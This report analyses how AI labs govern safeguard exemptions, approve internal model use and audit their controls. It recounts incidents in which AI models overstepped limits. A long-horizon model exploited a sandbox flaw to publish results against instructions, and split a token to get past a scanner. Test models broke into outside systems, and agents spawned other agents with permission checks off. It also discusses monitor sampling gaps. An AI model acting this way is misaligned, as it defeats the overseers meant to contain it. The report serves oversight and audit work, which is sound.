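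Anthropic had at least kept the raw transcripts, so it could search them later, but it had no such record in another case from the same risk report. As ai.rud.is describes it, an employee whose AI use nobody logged gave an agent an open-ended task on machines with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned about the agents from the deletions. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a log.

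### What the later review could miss

To look for misuse on the feedback platforms, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message a person had sent during the eleven months for harmful biological content. Staff then read some of the flagged transcripts.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
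| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have helped with either honest research or building a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

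That conclusion is probably right, because few people want to build a biological weapon, and few of those would think of taking a job rating chatbot answers. But the review is weaker evidence for it than the 133 million exchanges searched might suggest.

People who read only the conversations the screen flags can't catch the ones it misses. Suppose five of the conversations were attempts to get help with a weapon. If the requests were blatant and the screen catches 80 per cent of such requests, the chance that it would miss all five is 0.2^5, or about 0.03 per cent. If the contractor disguised them so well that the screen catches only 10 per cent, the chance is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. Anthropic could get a rough idea of the true catch rate from its red-teaming exercises, by checking what share of the deliberate requests for dangerous biology the screen flagged.

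A patient attacker might also never send a message that looks harmful by itself. Anthropic has made this point about its customers, and ai.rud.is reports that the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can find patterns across many requests. The same reasoning weakens the argument from short conversations. The 133 million exchanges average about 2,700 per person. Anthropic's threat model assumes that a novice would need dozens of questions answered over weeks or months, and a contractor could have spread those over many short conversations. Short conversations are reassuring only if reviewers also looked at each person's conversations together.

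The red-teaming transcripts deserved more attention than they got. Anthropic had identified red-teaming as the kind of job that could have given an attacker access, and a red-teamer can easily explain asking about weapons. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts and found nothing clearly concerning. By the 3/n rule, misuse could still be present in up to about 10 per cent of them, or nearly 40 transcripts. The true number is probably zero, but reading the other 348 would have taken one person only a few weeks.

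Most of the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams are probably safety tests, but any questions from a dishonest employee would be in the same set. A lab that sets aside its own staff's transcripts can't use the review to rule out misuse by insiders.

The people reading the transcripts can be wrong too. They can see what someone asked but not why, and they may start to expect false alarms. In separate work on its model training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false positives and left flawed environments in use too long.

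### Why the February rating changed

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off on the contractor platforms. The company rated the risk of its models helping someone make known types of chemical or biological weapon as very low. It had not considered the human feedback platforms as a possible place for misuse. In August, it raised the February rating to low.

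Anthropic raised the rating even though its review found no clear misuse, because the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". This reasoning is sound. If a company overlooks a gap of this size for eleven months, its methods for finding gaps are poor, even if nobody exploited this one. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was worrying about the right thing, and was troubled by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect.

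Anthropic had also promised in 2025 to keep an inventory of its deployed models across the places where people used them, and to assess whether it could still provide classifiers, access controls and monitoring in each. This should have helped, but perhaps the inventory left out the feedback platforms and their 50,000 users because Anthropic defined deployment as use by customers, which excluded contractors.

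The February change is separate from another one in the same report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes how the company raised its current estimate of the risk from misaligned models, also from very low to low, after recent cybersecurity incidents. That increase was unrelated to the contractor platforms.

Anthropic says it disclosed its failures partly to encourage other labs to check for similar gaps. Other labs may have had them, but The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

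### The contractors who obtained an API key

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company about a different problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, and were using Anthropic's models for things other than their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access without biological classifiers to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models.

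Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors got no weights or customer data. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. He thinks someone would be more likely to use such a key to collect answers for training a rival model than to make a weapon.

The 90-minute response time is good, but it is counted from the tip. Anthropic's monitoring had not detected the misuse in the several weeks before that. In 2025, the company had identified theft of an exempt customer's API key as a way around its classifiers, and had hired firms to look for leaked keys on black markets. Those searches wouldn't catch contractors who keep the key and use it themselves.

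A lab can make a stolen key much less useful by tying it to particular machines, models and tasks. For example, a contractor's key could work only inside the labelling software and only with the models in that week's assignment. It should carry a classifier exemption only if the assignment needs one.

### Tests with the safeguards deliberately off

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into outside computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were running with safeguards deliberately turned off, which was a reasonable exemption by itself.

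In the three cases that Anthropic reported, the company had allowed models to run without cyber safeguards in an outside evaluator's environment. A mistake in the environment's configuration gave them unintended internet access. In a fourth case, which the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access as well. According to ai.rud.is, an OpenAI model whose cyber classifiers were disabled also took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests.

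The danger came from combining two permissions, one to run without cyber safeguards and one to use the internet. A model without those safeguards can do little harm in a sealed environment, and many models with safeguards use the internet. Someone who approves only the removal of safeguards may not know or ask whether the model can reach the internet. In Anthropic's three cases, the people running the tests were mistaken about this, so somebody had to check the environment itself instead of relying on their answer.

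Little monitoring remained. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to ai.rud.is, the sampling rate for this kind of traffic is 0.2 per cent, which would give a monitor a one in 500 chance of seeing any particular harmful step. Anthropic discovered its three cases only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 runs from old tests. In a follow-up letter, US Representative Casar's office complained that the company hadn't fully answered which models, period and types of evaluation those runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents.

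Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. For its own tests, it built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape the test environment and unexpected internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a well-designed compensating control because it lets the model attack the practice target but nothing else.

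Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before each evaluation.
- API keys stay outside the environment.
- Every prompt lists the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network the model may use.
- A monitor that has the same list watches the run as it happens, ends it if the model goes beyond the limits, and alerts a person.

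If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far. The company said in August that it was writing similar practices for customers who use Mythos 5. In October it cut off web access in all of its own tests, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

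OpenAI announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring in late August. It also gave outside researchers access to information about what had happened. In *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Newton (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail, given how lightly the United States regulates AI companies.

### An exemption record

A lab could have caught most of these problems earlier by requiring a record for every exemption. The record needs at least six fields:

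- **Owner:** the named person who answers for the exemption and must end it when the need ends.
- **Approver:** someone from another team, who also checks what else the exempt users or models can do, such as reach the internet.
- **Scope:** the accounts, models and safeguards involved, and the largest number of people who may use the exemption.
- **Expiry:** the date on which the safeguards come back on unless someone approves a renewal.
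- **Logging:** where the system records what the safeguards would have blocked, in a place where neither the owner nor the users can turn the recording off.
- **Reviewer:** the person who reads that log on a fixed schedule, and who is neither the owner nor a user.

SAP's firefighter accounts have most of these features, but they exempt one user for a short job. A classifier exemption can cover thousands of people for months, so it is more important to limit how many people it covers.

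The table fills in the record for Anthropic's internal-use setting. The entries in the second column are invented, on the assumption that the setting was for a small group of staff.

| Field | Possible entry in May 2025 | What happened on the contractor platforms | When the field would have exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The engineer in charge of internal testing | The setting also covered vendors' traffic | Probably never, unless the owner checked who was using it |
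| Approver | A manager on the safeguards team | Nobody seems to have approved an exemption for contractors | Before launch, if the approver had to agree to each platform |
| Scope | 200 named staff accounts | About 50,000 people had access | When the first contractor logged in |
| Expiry | 90 days | The classifiers stayed off for eleven months | August 2025, when someone had to justify a renewal |
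| Logging | A separate store that the setting can't affect | The setting turned off the log | Within about two weeks, at the rate the later search suggests |
| Reviewer | A safeguards analyst, every month | Reviewers received nothing | June 2025, if the analyst asked why the log was empty |

The exemption's scope would have exposed the gap fastest, followed by logging. The owner's and approver's names would have helped little by themselves, because this was an accident and everyone involved could have been acting in good faith. The approver would matter much more against a dishonest employee.

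Nobody would have filled in the form, because people don't request an exemption when they don't know they are granting one. The software therefore has to check for the record itself and keep a safeguard on unless it finds a current record that covers the account making the request. Under this rule, the classifiers would have been on for the contractors from the first day, and the worst result of a missing record would have been a complaint from someone whose work had stopped.

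The scope must also be specific enough for software to check. If the record had covered "internal traffic", the contractors' conversations would have matched it, because they carried the internal label. A list of accounts takes more work to maintain, but it makes extending the exemption by mistake much harder. For evaluations, the scope should include the network the model can reach, and the software should test the connection before each run instead of relying on the entry.

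The paperwork need not take long. A lab with 200 exemptions that each last 90 days would process about 800 renewals a year. At 20 minutes each, they would take roughly 270 hours, or less than a fifth of one person's working year. Reading the logs would take longer, but a lab that doesn't have time to read them has probably granted too many exemptions. A bigger risk is that owners renew everything by habit. The form could require them to enter how many people have used the exemption since the last renewal, and the software could withdraw it from anyone who hasn't used it.

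The collected records would also help an attacker, since they list the people and keys worth targeting. The lab should therefore restrict who can read the full list. As with its list of permissions, it should also prevent anyone who can edit the list from using anything on it.

Outside users are likely to argue most about logging. A drug company may want the classifiers turned off because they block its research, and no records kept because that research is commercially secret. Each request is understandable, but granting both would recreate the fault on the contractor platforms. The lab could store the company's exchanges separately, limit who may read them and delete them after a fixed period. That period has to be longer than the lab usually takes to discover a mistake. If Anthropic had kept the contractors' transcripts for only 30 days, its review could have covered only the last of the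 eleven months.

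## Approving the use of a new model inside the lab

Staff at an AI lab usually start using a new model weeks or months before any customer does. If the lab waits until the release decision to check whether the model is safe, the check comes too late to cover this internal use, and the lab may never check a model it doesn't release.

### Why internal use needs its own decision

The model staff use is often the lab's strongest, and it usually has more access than a customer's copy. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that an external chatbot can't run code on the company's servers, whereas an internal research model may read private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. The lab may also omit some of the safeguards it would put on a product, because it knows who the users are.

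Mistakes are also harder to notice when only staff use a model. Users spotted the changes to Grok's prompt because Grok was answering the public. The same changes might have lasted much longer if xAI's staff had been its only users. Staff who use a model to write code or training data for its successor may also pass on its flaws, which is why Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of the products that customers eventually get.

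The people who know most about a new model usually want to use it. A research lead who expects it to finish a month of experiments in a week will be tempted to interpret an ambiguous test result in the model's favor, even when acting in good faith. Banks don't let traders confirm their own trades, and a lab has the same reason to have someone else confirm that a model is ready.

### Mythos Preview and Model 2

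Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. According to Delaney and colleagues, the company then released the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to sell it generally, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself.

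Approving internal use in February may well have been reasonable, because Anthropic knows who its employees are and trying a model on real work is one way to find out what it can do. But whoever approved it had less evidence than the people who limited the release in April, and outsiders couldn't question that approval until the model was public.

Anthropic may never make a release decision about Model 2. It told Axios that Model 2 is one of many "exploratory versions" of models that it trains but doesn't intend to release. Staff still use Model 2 heavily. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026) lists writing software, generating training data and automating other engineering tasks among its uses.

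Model 2 is also better than its predecessors at some of the work that Anthropic's researchers do. In one of the company's tests, a model has to find the root cause of problems that staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8 per cent, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could completely replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

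Anthropic reviews a model before wide internal use. Mowshowitz reports that this review is much shorter than a full one and consists mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. Most or all of the evidence comes from earlier checkpoints, versions of the model saved partway through training. Anthropic first deployed Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls. This was a sensible precaution, but Model 2 still seems to have gone into heavy use with less testing than a model gets before release.

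Mowshowitz suggests that the main review should perhaps come before wide internal use, since that may pose the greatest danger. But the finished model doesn't exist until late in the process, and testing it fully takes time. A lab could compromise by allowing limited use after the short review and setting a date by which the model must pass the full tests or staff lose access. The release provides that date for a model like Mythos Preview, but somebody has to choose one for a model like Model 2.

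### Who decides at three labs

OpenAI has published the clearest chain of approval. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and top management can accept or reject the recommendations. The table compares this with what Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published. At all three labs, the proposal to use a new model presumably comes from the team that built it or wants to use it.

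| Lab | Who assesses | Who decides | Who can check the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company | OpenAI's leadership | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these decisions |
| Anthropic | Key stakeholders, mostly through discussion | Its public policy summary names nobody for internal use | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through briefings and reviews of risk reports |
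| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable | A corporate governance body | No separate body with a published veto over internal use |

At OpenAI, the executives who decide whether staff may use a new model are also responsible for the pace of the company's research, so they benefit from approving it. The Safety Advisory Group can object, but the executives may reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions, which is a weaker check than requiring the committee's approval first. Anthropic probably has the same conflict of interest, because the key stakeholders in a new model are likely to include the heads of the teams that want it.

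Anthropic says the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve or reject the reviewers. But risk reports come out every few months, and staff may have been using a new model for most of that time before a report appears. An employee who objects sooner can use the company's channels for reporting breaches of its policy, which since February have included a way to make informal inquiries.

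These frameworks only partly cover internal use. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" threshold. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The framework treats a significant agent that only staff use as a covered deployment if it is a substantial advance on earlier systems. An internal model that is only slightly better than the last one but has much wider access might not qualify.

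This distinction began to matter in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold, in cybersecurity. The framework may soon change, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August that the company was preparing another version. OpenAI keeps a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the EU, so an auditor who wants to know its rules on internal use has to read both.

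In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with alignment tests and close monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has tools, as well as most other uses. However, this monitoring starts only after someone has approved the use. OpenAI may move some decisions even earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it argued that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues a major training run.

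Google DeepMind used to review safety cases only before external launches. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The extension doesn't cover small deployments or models whose main danger is something else, such as biology. Delaney and colleagues note that the September 2025 version of its safety framework also describes possible safeguards for "high-stakes internal deployments" in which a model might undermine human control.

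### A model that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's experience with a model built for very long tasks is good evidence for approving internal use in stages. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access to the model, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what went wrong.

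In one case, the company told the model to post the results of an experiment only on Slack, its internal chat system. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions to submit results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox, a sealed computing environment, blocked them from the internet. This one spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one and used it to submit the results publicly.

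In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, a kind of digital pass, to recover other systems' private solutions. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. In its comments to the user, the model wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had caught none of this, partly because they were designed for models that work for shorter periods. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run, because a harmful sequence can be made up of steps that each look harmless. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user.

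OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier tasks with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity. That rating seems too lenient for one of them, a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop and failed only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

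If OpenAI had given the model to everybody at once based on its test results, it would have had many more failures to find and more work to interrupt when it withdrew the model. Even with the limited deployment, OpenAI couldn't reverse one effect. It closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Staff in an early pilot should therefore not give the model access to anything that can publish, send or delete, however well it did in testing.

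### When use outruns approval

An approved model can still do work that nobody approved. At Anthropic, for example, unlogged agents deleted a large number of jobs. The employee involved was presumably allowed to use AI, and the computing cluster was there for staff to use, but probably nobody had approved running unmonitored agents on it.

Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview had already listed "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model keeps running inside the company without permission, among the ways a model could do serious harm. The agents in this incident were working for an employee and were probably only careless, but a malicious agent would have had the same access and been equally unmonitored. Mowshowitz quotes the company as admitting that its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees, or all use in clusters with very sensitive resources. Approval to use a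 new model should be hardest to get for those clusters.

A lab should therefore approve particular uses of a model as well as the model itself. An approval for a chat assistant shouldn't carry over to an agent that works overnight and can start other agents. Any agents it starts should share its limits, log and expiry date, since otherwise one approval can have the effect of hundreds. The software that starts agents can enforce this by refusing to run if the account isn't monitored or the task has no current approval, which in Anthropic's case would have shown the employee an error message.

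### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are two of the few laws that directly mention internal use. Their texts are almost identical, according to Delaney and colleagues. Each requires developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers should also consider whether their safeguards are adequate when they decide whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". They must report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

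SB 53 requires the framework to cover how a developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people both inside and outside the company.

But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither state sets a minimum standard for the company's plan. A developer has to describe what it does and then do it. If its framework let the head of research approve internal use without anyone else's agreement, the developer could comply by following that rule. The laws do make a bad arrangement visible, which may embarrass a company into improving it.

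The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies only to companies that sign it, though other developers must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. The Code defines "use" to include a signatory's own use of a model, and it counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must also tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

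Kwon and Casper examined these rules as of January 2026 and found that it is often unclear when the rules begin to apply. Neither state defines "extensively". Staff use Model 2 so heavily that it would probably count, and Anthropic covered it in its August report, but a company whose model is used by 50 researchers could argue either way. In the EU, a system can come under the AI Act when a company puts it into service for its own use. But the Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, and a lab might claim that much of its work is research.

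The rules are also written as if a model stays more or less the same between reports. A product has versions, but a lab can retrain an internal model every week and connect it to new systems every day. In three months, an assistant that only read code could become an agent that launches training runs. Neither state defines which changes require a new disclosure before the next report is due, and under the EU's Code the developer largely decides which changes matter.

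Kwon and Casper's main worry about enforcement is that regulators depend on the developer for nearly everything they know. The state laws give regulators summaries of risk, but not the test results behind them or any independent way to check them. A proposed federal law would let officials demand code and weights, but they would first need to know which company to ask, and the law's penalties would apply only after an external release. By comparison, the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants. Even invited reviewers may see little. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

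### How banks approve a model

Banks have a similar conflict over the mathematical models they use to price loans and measure risk. A trading desk that builds its own risk model has a reason to prefer one that makes its trades look safe. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published guidance asking banks to have models checked by people who didn't build them, don't use them, and have no stake in the result.

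The regulators wanted "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus rises when the trading desk makes money lacks the right incentives. One who can't follow the mathematics will accept whatever the desk tells them, as staff at Société Générale accepted Jérôme Kerviel's explanations. An honest expert whom managers can ignore has no influence. The regulators therefore wanted control staff to be able to restrict how a bank uses a model. These staff could temporarily approve an unvalidated model, but with limits on its use and a deadline for finishing the checks.

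In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office exceeded its risk limit. It had developed a new model that roughly halved the measured risk, which brought the office back under the limit. The bank had reviewers to check new models, but its own investigation, published a year later, found that they had been under pressure to approve this one quickly and may have overlooked its faults as a result. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made prices seem steadier than they were. The office went on to lose more than $6 billion. Bad trades caused the losses, but a correct model would have made the danger harder to ignore.

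Risk is harder to measure for an AI lab's reviewers than for a bank's, because a bank can compare its model's forecasts with what the market did, while a lab has little experience of how a new model behaves in real work. The model may also act differently when it can tell it is being tested, and some tests have become too easy. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". This makes it even more important that a lab's reviewers have the power to restrict use, since they will often have to approve something they are unsure about.

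### An approval from request to expiry

Imagine a lab that has just finished training a model. The head of coding tools wants all 2,000 technical staff to have it, and the lab handles the request as follows:

1. The head of coding tools submits a request that identifies the exact checkpoint, the tasks, the systems the model will reach, any safeguards that will be off, and the number of users.
2. A review team from outside research tests that checkpoint with the access it would really have. Anything the team has no time to test becomes a restriction. If nobody has tested how the model behaves overnight, for example, it may not run overnight.
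3. The head of the review team approves a pilot for 50 people over ten working days. The model can't reach weights, training data, safeguards or the monitoring system.
4. The team reads what the monitor flags and a random sample of what it doesn't, then decides whether to widen access, change the limits or withdraw the model.
5. Approval for wider use expires after 90 days. It ends sooner if the lab retrains the model, connects it to a new system or discovers a serious incident.

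A pilot of this size is useful but can't rule out rare failures. If each of the 50 people runs five sessions a day, the reviewers have 2,500 sessions after ten days. Suppose the model does something dangerous once in every 2,000 sessions. The chance that it does so at least once during the pilot is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^2,500 ≈ 71%

If the monitor detects only 60 per cent of these actions, the chance that reviewers learn of at least one falls to about 53 per cent.

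If the monitor catches every failure and finds none in the pilot, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.12 per cent. With 2,000 staff running 10,000 sessions a day, that would still allow up to 12 failures a day. A lab can accept this if a failure means a broken test program, but not if it means poisoned training data. A clean pilot therefore justifies giving more people the same access, but not giving the model access to things it couldn't touch in the pilot.

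Staff sometimes need a new model before its pilot is finished. For example, if the security team finds an intruder in the network on a Saturday night, it may want the model to search the logs immediately. An on-call reviewer could let named people use the model for 24 hours on a read-only copy of the logs. If no reviewer answers within half an hour, the head of the security team could start alone under the same limits, and a reviewer would read the record the next day. Some uses would stay forbidden even in an emergency, such as letting an untested model edit the lab's training data.

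In a harder case, the chief executive wants all 2,000 staff to have the model immediately because a competitor has just announced something better, but the reviewer refuses. If the executive can overrule the refusal alone, the reviewer is only an adviser and the duties are not separated. A better rule would always let the executive stop a model alone, because a mistaken stop wastes time but does little other harm. To widen the model's use against the reviewer's advice, the executive would have to give written reasons and get the agreement of the board's safety committee, which would also receive the reviewer's objection.

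This works only if the reviewer can refuse without risking their pay or job. The committee should set the reviewer's pay, and any dismissal should need its approval. Otherwise, the reviewer will be in the same position as FTX's engineers. An executive who controls the board could still get their way, but they would have to involve several other people and leave a record, which would deter some executives.

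### The cost to safety research

Approval gates slow down safety researchers as well as everyone else. People who study how models deceive or disobey need to work on the newest model, since an older one may not have the behaviour they are looking for. Internal use also produces safety evidence, as OpenAI found with its long-running model, so a lab that waited to understand a new model before using it might never understand it. Researchers who have to wait two weeks for every experiment may also bypass the gate, which would leave the lab with less control than before.

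The approval required for a new model should depend on the risk, so that most experiments are barely delayed. The tiers below are one way to do this.

| What the model can do | Who approves | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions, or run in a sealed environment | The team's own lead, with automatic logging | Minutes |
| Write code that someone else reviews before it runs | A reviewer from another team | One day |
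| Act unattended on internal systems | The review team, after a pilot | Two or three weeks |
| Change weights, training data, safeguards or monitoring | The review team and the board's safety committee | Until the full tests are complete |

Tiers also save reviewers' time. Suppose a lab receives 100 requests a month. The 70 in the lowest tier take no reviewer time, the 20 in the next take one hour each, the 8 in the third take 40 hours each, and the 2 in the highest take 200 hours each. The total is 740 hours a month, or the work of between four and five full-time reviewers. Spending 40 hours on every request would take 25 reviewers, and the two most dangerous requests would each get 40 hours of review instead of the 200 they need.

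People will describe their work as less risky than it is. A researcher might ask for a coding assistant and then leave it running all weekend. Software should therefore assign the tier based on the permissions the model would have, and reject any action outside them. Researchers could then shorten their wait by giving up access they don't need. Someone who wants to know whether a model will lie to its user can usually find out in a sealed environment, as long as somebody has checked that it is sealed. That check went wrong in the tests that Anthropic ran with safeguards off.

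Some safety research will still have to wait. A team may have a good purpose for using a new model, such as generating alignment training data for the next one, but a hidden flaw in that data could do as much harm as a flaw in any other training data. The reviewers should handle that team's request first and test the model as thoroughly as they would for any other team.

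## Checking that the controls work

To find out whether a lab's controls work, an auditor has to start by checking what the lab's systems allow. Contractors used Anthropic's models without biological classifiers for eleven months, and an auditor who read only the company's policies could easily have missed this, because the contractors' exemption existed only in a software setting.

### An audit in four steps

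The auditor first extracts from the systems a list of every person, account and data flow that can bypass a control, then compares it with the list that managers approved. Suppose the approved list has 200 exemptions, the extracted list has 260, and 190 appear on both. The 70 that nobody approved are the most urgent. The 10 that appear only on the approved list also need explaining. Someone may have already revoked them, or they may work through a route that the auditor's search didn't cover.

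The auditor should run the search personally, since an administrator with something to hide could leave lines out. Counting users also helps. Anthropic's internal-use setting covered roughly 50,000 contractors, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the company's whole workforce in 2025 at 1,300. Counting the people with "internal" traffic would have revealed that something was wrong.

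Next, the auditor randomly samples occasions when people used an exemption and compares each one with the approval and the log. The auditor checks what the user did as well as whether the form is complete. If an engineer got permission to inspect one damaged file, the log should show access to that file only.

The auditor then attempts a few forbidden requests, with written permission from someone senior outside the teams under test. For example, the auditor might try to:

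- approve their own request after logging out and back in;
- open the weights with a permission that expired yesterday;
- switch off a classifier's log along with the classifier;
- have an AI agent approve a change in a colleague's name.

The approvers shouldn't know that a test is under way, and the test doesn't need to put real weights at risk. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to set out fake model weights as traps for intruders and to hire outside specialists to simulate insider attacks. An auditor could request the fake weights instead of the real ones.

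These attempts give much better evidence about software than about people. Software that rejects self-approval once will probably keep rejecting it until somebody changes it, but a person who refuses one bad request may approve the next. An approver who refuses five planted requests out of five could still be letting through up to 45 per cent of bad requests, because someone with that failure rate would refuse all five about 5 per cent of the time (0.55^5).

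Finally, the auditor checks whether reviewers have refused any real requests and what happened after each refusal. If the requester went to a different approver, or a manager overruled the refusal, the control failed even though the reviewer did the job properly. A team with no refusals may have careful requesters, so the auditor should send it test requests that should be refused before concluding that its reviewers aren't reading requests.

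### How many uses to sample

If a share p of all uses is improper, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one improper use is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 per cent of uses of privileged access are improper, a random sample of 50 uses has only a 39 per cent chance of including at least one improper use, so an auditor who checks 50 and finds nothing has learned little. A sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance.

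| Share of uses that are improper | Sample of 50 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 63% |

The table's figures are correct only if the auditor recognises every improper use in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half, the 95 per cent figure falls to 78 per cent.

Sampling is a good way to find bad habits, such as giving vague reasons or keeping permissions too long, because these recur, but it can easily miss a single serious incident. If one of 10,000 uses was a theft of the weights, a sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. The auditor should therefore read every record in which someone copied a full set of weights, changed a log or extended an exemption to a new group, and sample only the rest.

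### Signs of decay between audits

Controls can weaken between audits as staff get busier and exemptions pile up. Managers can track a few numbers to notice this early, but each can be misleading.

| Measure | Possible sign of decay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exemptions | It grows faster than the staff | Someone can merge 40 narrow exemptions into one broad one |
| Age of exemptions | Many have outlived the work they were for | A renewal may reset the date, so an old exemption looks new |
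| Share past expiry | Permissions still work after their end date | Owners can bring it to zero by renewing everything |
| Refusal rate | It falls towards zero | Staff may have learned what not to ask for, and a high rate may only reflect badly filled-in forms |
| Time spent per approval | It drops to a few seconds | An approver can leave a request open on the screen while making coffee |
| Share of logs reviewed | It falls as use grows | It leaves out whatever the system never logged |

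Average coverage can also be misleading. According to ai.rud.is, one of the AI monitors that check Anthropic's internal traffic covered roughly half of the text from Anthropic staff's agent software, but the incidents that led the company to raise its misalignment rating all happened in traffic that the monitor sampled at 0.2 per cent. A lab should report coverage separately for each kind of traffic, starting with the kinds that could do the most damage.

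"Reviewed" can also mean several things. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag suspicious actions, a second stage removes likely false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week. Mowshowitz notes that the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. If a lab's first stage catches 80 per cent of harmful actions and its second discards 60 per cent of those, a person sees only 32 per cent of all harmful actions, even if the monitors read every line. Anthropic's coverage is probably better now than these figures suggest, because it said on 31 August that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

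Managers shouldn't turn any of these numbers into a target. A team that must refuse 5 per cent of requests will refuse some harmless ones to meet its quota. Managers would do better to treat a sudden change in a number as a reason to send in the auditor.

### An audit team inside the lab

Banks and listed companies usually have an internal audit team, which checks the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers who run those controls. Gomez and colleagues proposed in December 2025 that frontier labs should have one too. They found that outside checks on labs covered particular models and security certificates, but found little evidence that these checks also covered how the companies govern themselves.

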